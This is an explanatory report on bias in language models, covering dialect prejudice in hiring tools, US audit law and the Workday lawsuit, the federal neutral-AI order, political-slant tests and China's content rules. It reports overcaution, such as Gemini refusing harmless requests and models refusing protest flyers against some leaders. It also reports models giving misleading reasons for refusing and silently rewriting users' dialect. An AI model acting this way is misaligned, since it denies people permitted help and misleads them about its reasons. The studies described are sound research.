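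Removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of the 50 group names helped, but it had drawbacks. On a broader set of questions, GPT-2's refusals of safe requests fell from 34% to 23%, but its refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 61% to 49%. A second model, Pythia, refused slightly more safe requests after the filtering. Filtering by name is therefore a crude remedy. Adding harmless conversations about the same groups might work better, because the model could then learn that mentioning a group doesn't make a request unsafe.

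These models are tiny by current standards, and commercial developers now train on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but the problem has still appeared in later models. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, thousands of prompts on gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but not when users wrote the instruction in AAE, which suggests that the models were reacting to the stated identity.

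### What the remedies have achieved

Liu hoped that more varied raters would counterbalance old biases, but none of these experiments changed who the raters were, so this is still untested for dialect. AAE speakers would be more likely to notice when a model mocks or "corrects" their language, but like other raters, they would struggle to spot a difference in how it treats two prompts they never see together. Training can also override the preferences of a minority of raters.

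Barnhart and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate the preference data into African American English (AAE). Training on the translations shifted the model's associations somewhat but left the overall pattern in place. The translations were artificial, and more exposure to a dialect doesn't teach a model to judge its speakers equally.

Counterfactual training data addresses the problem more directly, using pairs of examples that differ only in the feature the model should ignore and have the same correct answer. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the standard version. The gap shrank for about half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, although the paper gives conflicting lists of which ones. When the model rated tweets in pairs, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, including intelligence. Simply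 telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied from run to run.

A newer method changes the model's internal activity while it writes, without retraining it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes six open-weight models that tended to continue AAE text in Standard English. The researchers measured the average difference between a model's internal activity on AAE and on standard text, then added a little of that difference at the four layers where it mattered most. This improved the match with the user's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative. The method is a promising way to stop a model from rewriting people's language, but it may not make the model judge them fairly. It also requires access to the model's internals.

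Developers can use bias tests before release to find what to change in a model. The reversal on names is indirect evidence that this works, and also that developers fix what they test. A useful test would therefore include dialect as well as names, compare people side by side if the product will do so, and use the product's reasoning setting. If tested with reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1 would look much less biased than the version a customer might run with reasoning off.

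As a final safeguard, many employers have a person make the decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Caliskan and colleagues studied how biased AI advice affects that person's choices. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people without AI help chose candidates from different groups at equal rates, but those who received recommendations from a racially biased system followed them up to 90% of the time. Human review did little to correct the system's bias, so somebody has to check the final decisions.

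### New York's audits

*BiasLab* explains that New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias and the results are public. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The law sets no minimum ratio.

Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day and cites the state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The penalties will deter few employers if the city misses most violations.

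Even a properly enforced audit could overlook dialect prejudice. Suppose a tool behaves like the average model in Törnberg's tests, and one in ten applicants with Black names writes in AAE. All of them gain 3.1 percentage points from their names, and the AAE writers lose 30.5 points for their dialect. The average for the whole group is then

$$3.1 - 0.1 \times 30.5 = 0.05$$

or almost exactly zero. The audit would report equal treatment while a tenth of the group was 27 points worse off. The two effects come from different texts and might not add up so neatly, but any audit that looks only at group averages can miss this kind of offset.

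### When measures of fairness conflict

Critics of such laws also object that no single number can show whether a tool is fair, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. For example, a tool that passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in every group will still have different overall pass rates for two groups if one has a larger share of qualified applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
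|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 8 | 14 |
| Share of all applicants who pass | 56% | 38% |
| Share of those who pass who are qualified | 86% | 63% |

The tool makes errors at the same rate in both groups, which meets one common definition of fairness. It fails a second because the impact ratio is only 38/56, or 0.68. It fails a third because a pass is weaker evidence that an applicant from group B is qualified, and an employer might start to distrust those applicants. The employer could equalise the pass rates by setting a lower bar for group B, but would then be treating equally qualified people differently.

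The conflict between the measures means that a low impact ratio cannot prove discrimination by itself. It arises because the groups in the example differ in how many applicants are qualified. In a matched dialect test, both versions of a text have the same content and so describe equally qualified people. Every measure then requires no gap between the two versions. An auditor could use such a test alongside the impact ratio without deciding which definition of fairness is best. The "qualified" row may also be unreliable, because employers often judge qualification from past hiring decisions that may have been biased.

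### Mobley v. Workday

Job applicants can also sue, as Derek Mobley did in 2023. He sued Workday, whose software is used by more than 11,500 organisations, some of them to screen applicants, claiming that the software had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). A federal judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

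More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group. The court will hear arguments on 9 March 2027.

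Workday has a reasonable point about the differences between customers, since a feature that an employer never switched on can't have harmed its applicants. But rejected applicants can't see whether software scored them, and the records belong to the vendor and the employers, so applicants have difficulty getting the evidence they need. If the court breaks up the group, each applicant would have to find that evidence alone, often for a claim worth less than the legal costs.

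The case also tests how responsibility is divided between vendors and employers. Nobody is accountable if vendors can say that the decision was the employer's and employers can say that they trusted the software. According to Mills, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026.

Colorado tried to act before any applicant was harmed. As passed in 2024, its AI Act required developers of high-risk systems and the businesses that use them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including in hiring. The legislature voted in 2025 to postpone those duties from February to the end of June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump criticised the act by name in an order against state AI laws.

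## The US order on politically neutral AI

Guardrails against prejudice can make a model inaccurate. President Trump based federal purchasing policy on this argument in July 2025 and later used it against Colorado's act. The best-known example is from February 2024, when a new image generator in Google's chatbot Gemini drew Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers. Gizmodo (2024) reported that it also apparently refused to draw white people.

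Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's explanation. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users worldwide might ask for football players or someone walking a dog. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it misread as sensitive. Google turned off images of people about three weeks after the launch. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public.

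The first fault came from applying a reasonable rule without regard to context. A model that always draws a white man when asked for a picture of a doctor is repeating a stereotype, because the request doesn't specify race or sex. But a request for a German soldier in 1943 largely implies both.

Text models can overcorrect too. Törnberg found that models preferred Black names in hiring judgments. This is better evidence for Trump's argument than the images of Vikings, because it could affect who gets a job. But the same models penalised African American English, so removing the guardrails would not make them fair.

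### Two principles for federal buyers

Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on 23 July 2025. He said that day that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (*Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, Axios, 2025). The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles.

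The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

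The order works through contracts. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the system. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to other customers.

One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, evidently Google's Gemini. The order would do little about that failure, because it covers language models and Google had built Gemini's image generation on a separate image model, Imagen 2.

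The word "intentionally" leaves a larger gap. Suppose 60% of a developer's raters prefer the more liberal of two answers, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. With the penalty β at 0.1, feedback training would make the model give the liberal answer 98% of the time. The developer could still truthfully deny having intentionally encoded a partisan judgment.

The order also directs the budget office to let vendors meet the second principle by being open about a model's ideological judgments, for example by disclosing its system prompt or test results. A developer could then defend a model with a definite point of view if users could see what that view was.

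### How agencies applied the order

On 11 December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), its guidance to agencies on carrying out the order. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. For some uses, such as a chatbot that serves the public, agencies may also ask for system prompts, bias test results, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government.

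Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. National security systems are exempt, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies have to change only where practicable.

The neutrality requirement changed as it passed from one office to another.

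| Document | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" |
| OMB guidance, December 2025 | The same, without "such as DEI" |
| General Services Administration draft, March 2026 | No manipulation in favour of dogmas, again naming diversity, equity and inclusion |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | By default, no systematic favour or disfavour toward any party, ideology or viewpoint |
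| General Services Administration final clause, September 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |

The Energy Department's version, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Department of Energy, 2026), is the most even-handed of these because it protects every viewpoint without singling any out. Contractors must test for ideological and demographic bias, check every year that the model still complies, and correct at their own expense any systematic bias the government finds. If they fail to, the department can withhold payment. The clause doesn't yet apply to contracts with the outside organisations that run the department's national laboratories.

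The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, had more trouble. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), let the government test models with its own benchmarks and keep the methods secret, so a vendor could fail a neutrality test without learning what was in it. The draft also required vendors to allow any lawful government use. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic had rejected this condition in its dispute with the Defense Department.

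Companies objected that the neutrality rules were impractical. BSA, which represents software companies, called GSA's plan for implementing them infeasible. Many contractors resell or build on another company's model, and a coalition of them said they could not generally "guarantee model neutrality", according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

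The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that it covers products such as chatbots, agents and office software when a language model is a material feature and handles government data. GSA dropped the ban on encoding partisan judgments. But Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. If the government ends a contract for cause, the vendor is liable for removal costs up to 25% of the order's value.

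*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from how Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the cuts. She thought the cuts reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

The Pentagon followed on 20 October with template contract language, which its branches may adapt to each purchase. Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the White House directives is still mandatory. Neither OMB nor the Energy Department set a score that a model must reach, so the same product could pass at one office and fail at another.

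### Asking users where a model leans

Researchers have measured political slant in several ways, and the results depend on who or what judges the answers. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that respondents perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

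Respondents rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Google received this rating about 15 months after the Gemini episode, so one notorious failure doesn't reliably predict how people will rate a company's later models.

The team also told the models to take a neutral stance. The answers became more ambivalent, users saw them as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. A vendor could therefore make a model seem more neutral to federal users by changing its instructions, without retraining the version it sells to the public.

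These ratings measure perceived bias. If the evidence on a question favours one side, people may see an accurate answer as biased, and a model could improve its rating by hedging about well-established facts. This matters less for most of the study's topics, which involved trade-offs between values. But the order puts truth-seeking first, and an agency that relied only on users' ratings could reward models for being vague.

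### What counts as even treatment

OpenAI published a different test in October 2025. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and used a language model to grade the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed any sign of political bias.

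That last figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's test of November 2025 used paired prompts, the method that OMB gives as an example of a bias test. Each pair asks for the same task from opposite political sides. For example, one request might be for a short essay in favour of expanding rent control, and the other for an essay in favour of abolishing it. Suppose a model responds like this:

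| | Essay for expanding | Essay for abolishing |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 300 words | 290 words |
| Arguments | Four, with evidence | Two, without evidence |
| Caveats | One sentence at the end | An opening paragraph on harm to tenants |

The model wrote both essays at similar length but did not treat the requests evenly. Even treatment would mean arguing both cases with similar care and qualifying them to a similar degree. The essays don't need to be equally convincing, since one side may have better evidence. A model that refused both requests would be even-handed but useless, so Anthropic scored refusals separately.

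Anthropic tested the models on 1,350 pairs of prompts, with Claude as the main grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated 97% of the pairs evenly, compared with 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The companies have since released newer models.

A score of 95% leaves about 68 uneven pairs. A buyer would need to know their direction as well as their number, because a model has a consistent slant if all 68 favour the same side but not if they are split evenly. Paired prompts can also miss slant in the questions people ask most. A model might write equally good essays for and against rent control and still give a one-sided answer to someone who asks how it affects rents. Some pairs should not get equal treatment. A model that defended a false claim about vaccines as vigorously as a true one would violate the order's first principle to satisfy the second.

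Both companies wrote their own tests and used their own models as graders, and a grader may miss a slant it shares. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), the tested models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified only 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content. Comparing two essays may be easier than placing an article on a political scale, but these results are poor enough that people should check a sample of the grades.

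Sakhawat and colleagues also found that closed commercial models were much more progressive on cultural questions than open-weight ones, and concluded that a single left-right scale is not enough. A model could be liberal on cultural issues and conservative on economic ones, and averaging the two would make it look neutral.

### Who should set the defaults

The best argument for government involvement is that a handful of companies already decide how models talk about politics. Voters can't remove the owner of a chatbot with a billion users the way they can remove a president. Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that without better tools, technology executives effectively have to choose the models' ideological direction. He thinks this could produce healthy competition between models with different views, or a media system that billionaires control. Elon Musk showed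 that the second possibility is real when he spent hours trying to change Grok's politics through its system prompt.

The danger from a mild slant may be smaller than this suggests. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot quietly argue a political position for eight weeks, opinions hardly moved. Even if a slanted chatbot persuades nobody, federal agencies still have a good reason to insist on neutrality, because they serve people of every political view. Someone who asks a government chatbot about a pension should not get political arguments with the answer.

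Critics reply that a government can use its definition of neutrality to censor. The order's definition of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that a model should not incorporate, and the order names no right-wing dogma. Both concepts are politically contested, but researchers also study them. An agency could reasonably test whether a hiring tool marks down African American English. One official could dismiss the test as DEI, while another could defend it because the order also counts racial discrimination as part of DEI. Brookings asks what freedom from ideological dogmas would mean in practice, and vendors may respond by avoiding anything that might offend the current administration.

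Dropping the list of dogmas makes the rule's wording fairer, but officials still have discretion in applying it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that GSA's final clause gave less opportunity for "political weaponization" than earlier drafts. But he warned that an administration could still interpret "objectivity" broadly to pressure a vendor. A future left-wing president could do the same, so conservatives also have reason to worry about this power. It can lead to the state dictating what models may say about politics, as happens in China.

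A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. The government could publish its test questions and scoring method, include pairs of questions from across the political spectrum, and let outsiders repeat the tests. Vendors could then prepare for the questions, so the government would have to replace some regularly. Having to do this seems a smaller problem than using secret tests whose political balance nobody outside the government can check.

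### Buying and regulating

The First Amendment restricts the government much more when it regulates speech than when it buys a product for its own use. An agency can decide the content of a leaflet it orders, and the same reasoning supports its right to choose how its chatbot answers the public. Trump's order relies on this distinction. Under the order, the government should be "hesitant to regulate" what AI models do in the private market but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

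A law that required every chatbot to be politically neutral would be much harder to defend. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court's majority rejected the idea that a state may correct the ideological balance of private speech. This reasoning would apply to chatbots only if courts treat a developer's choices about a model's answers as speech.

The government also faces limits as a buyer. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not make groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving federal money to fight AIDS, because the condition reached beyond the programme being funded. By the same logic, an agency may specify how its own chatbot behaves, but it would have a weak legal case for refusing to buy from a company because of the output of the company's public chatbot.

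Companies often sell versions of the same model to the government and the public. If a developer retrains that model to win federal contracts, the government also changes what the public gets, without passing a law. Separate instructions for federal users would largely avoid this, and OMB lists customisable instructions among the features an agency may ask about. But instructions don't remove the tendencies a model learned in training, as Grok's troubles showed.

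### State laws and truthful answers

The December 2025 order against state AI laws went beyond government purchasing. GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* reports that it objected to a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state laws that make models alter truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. If the commission enforced that theory, it would be judging the truth of AI answers in the private market, which the July order had expressed reluctance to do.

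An executive order can't override a state law. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. GovWin expected states to resist, and California's transparency act, Connecticut's rule on AI in hiring and Minnesota's law against nudification tools all remained law in late 2026. They are poor tests of the argument about truthful outputs, because they require disclosure, assign responsibility for discrimination or ban fake sexual images.

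The argument has some force against a law that requires equal results, since equalizing pass rates can mean treating equally qualified applicants differently. It fails against a law that requires equal treatment, because forbidding a model to reject applications for their dialect alone would make its answers more accurate without hiding anything true.

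## China's content rules and their effect on models elsewhere

Trump's order on neutral AI applies to the models that federal agencies buy, while China's government sets political limits for every chatbot companies offer to the public on the mainland. The basic rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them jointly with six other central regulators, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023).

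### Core socialist values

Article 4 requires AI services and their users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of virtues such as patriotism and harmony. It forbids content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. It also contains two provisions that a Western regulator could have written, a ban on fake and harmful information and a requirement that companies prevent discrimination by ethnicity, faith, sex, age or health when they choose training data and train their models.

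Article 4's ban on content that harms the nation's image can conflict with its requirement that companies make their output more accurate. For example, an accurate account of how the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 would harm that image. The Measures don't specify which duty comes first, and the officials who decide work for the government whose image is at stake.

The government justifies the rules as protecting the public while leaving room for the industry. Article 1 gives their purpose as promoting the "healthy development and regulated use" of generative AI, preserving national security and the public interest, and protecting the rights of citizens and organisations. In Article 3, the government gives development and security equal weight and promises "tolerant and cautious" management. In keeping with this, the Measures exempt research and any system that its developer doesn't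 offer to the mainland public.

### Tests for what to refuse and what to answer

Nobody can directly measure whether a model upholds core socialist values, so companies need more specific criteria. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, turns the rules into tests. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) traces the standard to a technical document of February 2024 and a draft standard of May 2024. The current version took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

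The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under core socialist values and nine under discrimination. The rest include privacy violations, stolen trade secrets and unreliable medical information. Testers draw from three question banks.

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
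| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third bank must cover subjects including China's political system, history, image and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that refuses to discuss Chinese politics at all would therefore do badly on it, while one that answers critically could fail the first bank. This gives companies a reason to train models to give acceptable answers as well as to refuse.

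The thresholds are less strict than they appear. Only 50 of the 2,000 questions in the first bank need to concern inciting subversion, so a model could fail all 50 and still score 97.5%. But the Measures ban such content outright, so a company that relied on this leeway would be taking a serious risk.

The standard also covers training. Companies must reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must teach data labelers the relevant laws and test them, and a reviewer must approve every label used for safety training. If monitoring finds a problem, the company should retrain the model, for example by reinforcement learning. Askell and colleagues warned in 2021 that someone could twist the word "harmless" to cover censorship. In China, the state defines what labelers employed by private companies must treat as harmful.

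CSET considers it unclear how closely companies will follow the standards as they rush to release new models.

### Filing, labels and enforcement

In China, services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed the CAC's mandatory registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, pictures, audio and video have had to carry visible or embedded labels. The EU's marking rules began 11 months later.

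The CAC shares enforcement with the police and the departments for industry, education, broadcasting and the press. They can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and serious cases can lead to criminal charges. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against it.

*China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that a national campaign removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts. The campaign's stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people and harm to minors, all of which most governments would want to act against. But the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) did not break down the total, so outsiders can't tell how much of the material was fraud and how much was political. The CAC also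 said that Beijing's authorities had told platforms to get better at detecting new variants of banned material.

A company that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must keep the records and report to the authorities. Under the standard, companies should also suspend people who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" information. The Measures protect what users type only from illegal disclosure. Because the banned content includes political speech, a chatbot can be used to monitor its users as well as to give them censored information.

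### Refusals and altered answers

*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares the responses of nine models, four of them Chinese, to 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions drew on Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that the government had censored on social media. CEIAS reports that the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the questions and the others at most 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and more often inaccurate. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology or a different market can't fully explain it.

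Pan and Xu chose their questions in June 2023, and several of the models they tested are now obsolete. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) used newer models and a stricter comparison. It paired 32 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects with similar questions about other countries, matching the Tiananmen killings, for example, with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. In 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China but not the similar one. That count combines the results of many models, so it doesn't show how often any one of them censors. For example, if ten models each censored a fifth of the questions independently, about 89% of the questions would be censored by at least one model.

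Censorship can occur in the service or in the model itself. Alibaba's Qwen service, for example, sometimes blocks a request through a separate content inspection, and *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) counts these blocks as refusals. According to *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), earlier researchers traced DeepSeek-R1's censorship to the model's parameters. Someone who downloads R1 and runs it outside China therefore gets the censorship too, unless they retrain the model.

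Counting refusals would miss much of the slant in DeepSeek's models. When the Oversight Board tested them in March 2026, they almost never refused to give an opinion on a government. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered all 60 questions about China's leaders and institutions in their favour, and R1 did so in 84% of its answers. Both models always advised against protests targeting those leaders and institutions. Only 2% of R1's answers about Turkey were favourable, so it did not favour all governments.

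### Ten models and a protest flyer

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to see whether laws against criticising a government affect what models will write for people in other countries. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through an independent trust.

The Board chose five places that punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). It made seven kinds of request about four leaders or institutions in each place. Two were for criticism, in a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two were for arguments or satire in favour of violence. The Board repeated each request five times, in English from Australia, and got 13,524 usable responses.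 It counted a response as a refusal if the model avoided the task, for example by writing a flyer that praised its target.

Models refused to write the flyers and limericks 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% of the time for the restrictive ones. Refusals of the other requests did not differ significantly between the two groups. Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused more than 90% of requests involving violence.

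| Model | Criticism refused, permissive places | Criticism refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

American models can thus have as large a gap as Chinese ones, or a larger one. The gap is avoidable, because three of these models had almost none. Google's two models had very different results, so even one company's products may not follow a single policy.

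The models often gave misleading reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand, and sometimes said it didn't write such material about any political leader. But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. The Board warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

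In its study's most striking conclusion, the Oversight Board argues that models might not help someone in Brisbane who wants to protest about events in China. But its flyer request placed the protest in the country concerned and didn't mention Australia, so a model could reasonably have responded as if the user were in Beijing, where a flyer might lead to prison. A request that named Brisbane would have tested the claim directly.

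### State media in the training data

Chinese censorship could also reach foreign models through the text they are trained on. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) presents six linked studies of this.

The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, which is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. The researchers also gave commercial models the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between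 3% and almost 10% of these word for word, so they had probably seen the phrases in training.

In a third study, researchers tested cause and effect by further training Llama 2, an open-weight model, on scripted news, other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other texts had weaker effects. The original model answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy, while the version trained on the most scripted news called China a democracy.

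The team couldn't retrain commercial models, so it asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, without knowing which answer came from which version of the question. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On subjects other than China, they favoured each answer about equally often. Another model judged answers to questions from real users, with similar results.

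People in any country might write more warmly about it than foreigners do, even without state control. The sixth study examined this possibility in 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a language. Models described governments more favourably in the local language than in English mainly where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and such countries differ in other ways, but together with the Llama experiment it makes state control a better explanation than patriotism alone.

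*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* compared simplified Chinese, the standard on the mainland, with traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The comparison is useful because the language is largely the same and the main difference is the censorship the writers lived under. The paper found signs of censorship in every model it tested, including Western ones.

Most of the *Nature* audits date from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete the state media phrases at substantially higher rates. The higher rates show that the material is still in use, but they don't prove that the models' answers have become more slanted, because larger models tend to memorise more of everything.

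Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence chatbots, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026). China's state media were writing for Chinese readers, whereas some researchers suspect that certain Russian sites are written partly for AI models. Waight and colleagues worry that governments will now see a reason to influence chatbots deliberately.

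### Why models refuse

Training data alone doesn't explain the Oversight Board's results well. In the Llama experiment, state media changed the opinions the model expressed, most strongly in Chinese, whereas the Board recorded refusals in English. Models also learn to refuse mostly in post-training. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash were presumably trained on much the same web data as their rivals, yet they refused none of the requests for criticism.

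Companies might instead be cautious about the law. Most companies in the study tell users to obey local laws, and Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's ban on insulting the king. But Turkey also punishes insults to its president, and Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against him that the Board requested. Taiwan has no such restrictions in force, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise its authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. A legal policy would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but a learned association between Taiwan and political trouble might.

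Ordinary politeness explains the refusals even less well. A polite model should be more reluctant to mock a ruler in a limerick than to criticise one in a flyer, and should treat British and Thai kings alike. But most models that refused anything refused flyers more often than limericks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 readily complied with requests about King Charles.

Concern for the user's safety is a better explanation. Flyers are riskier than limericks, and among answers that advised against protesting, 57% mentioned risk for restrictive countries, compared with 12% for permissive ones. This caution would be sensible for a user in Bangkok who hadn't considered the danger, but an adult who wants to protest may have already accepted the risk. Concern for safety also can't explain the results for Taiwan.

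The Board could not determine the cause, but it suggests that weak differences may come from training data and more consistent ones from alignment. Most likely, developers trained models to be careful with dangerous or sensitive subjects and didn't check how that caution varied by country. Raters who see one request at a time would have trouble noticing this variation, as they would with dialect prejudice.

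### Disclosure and due diligence

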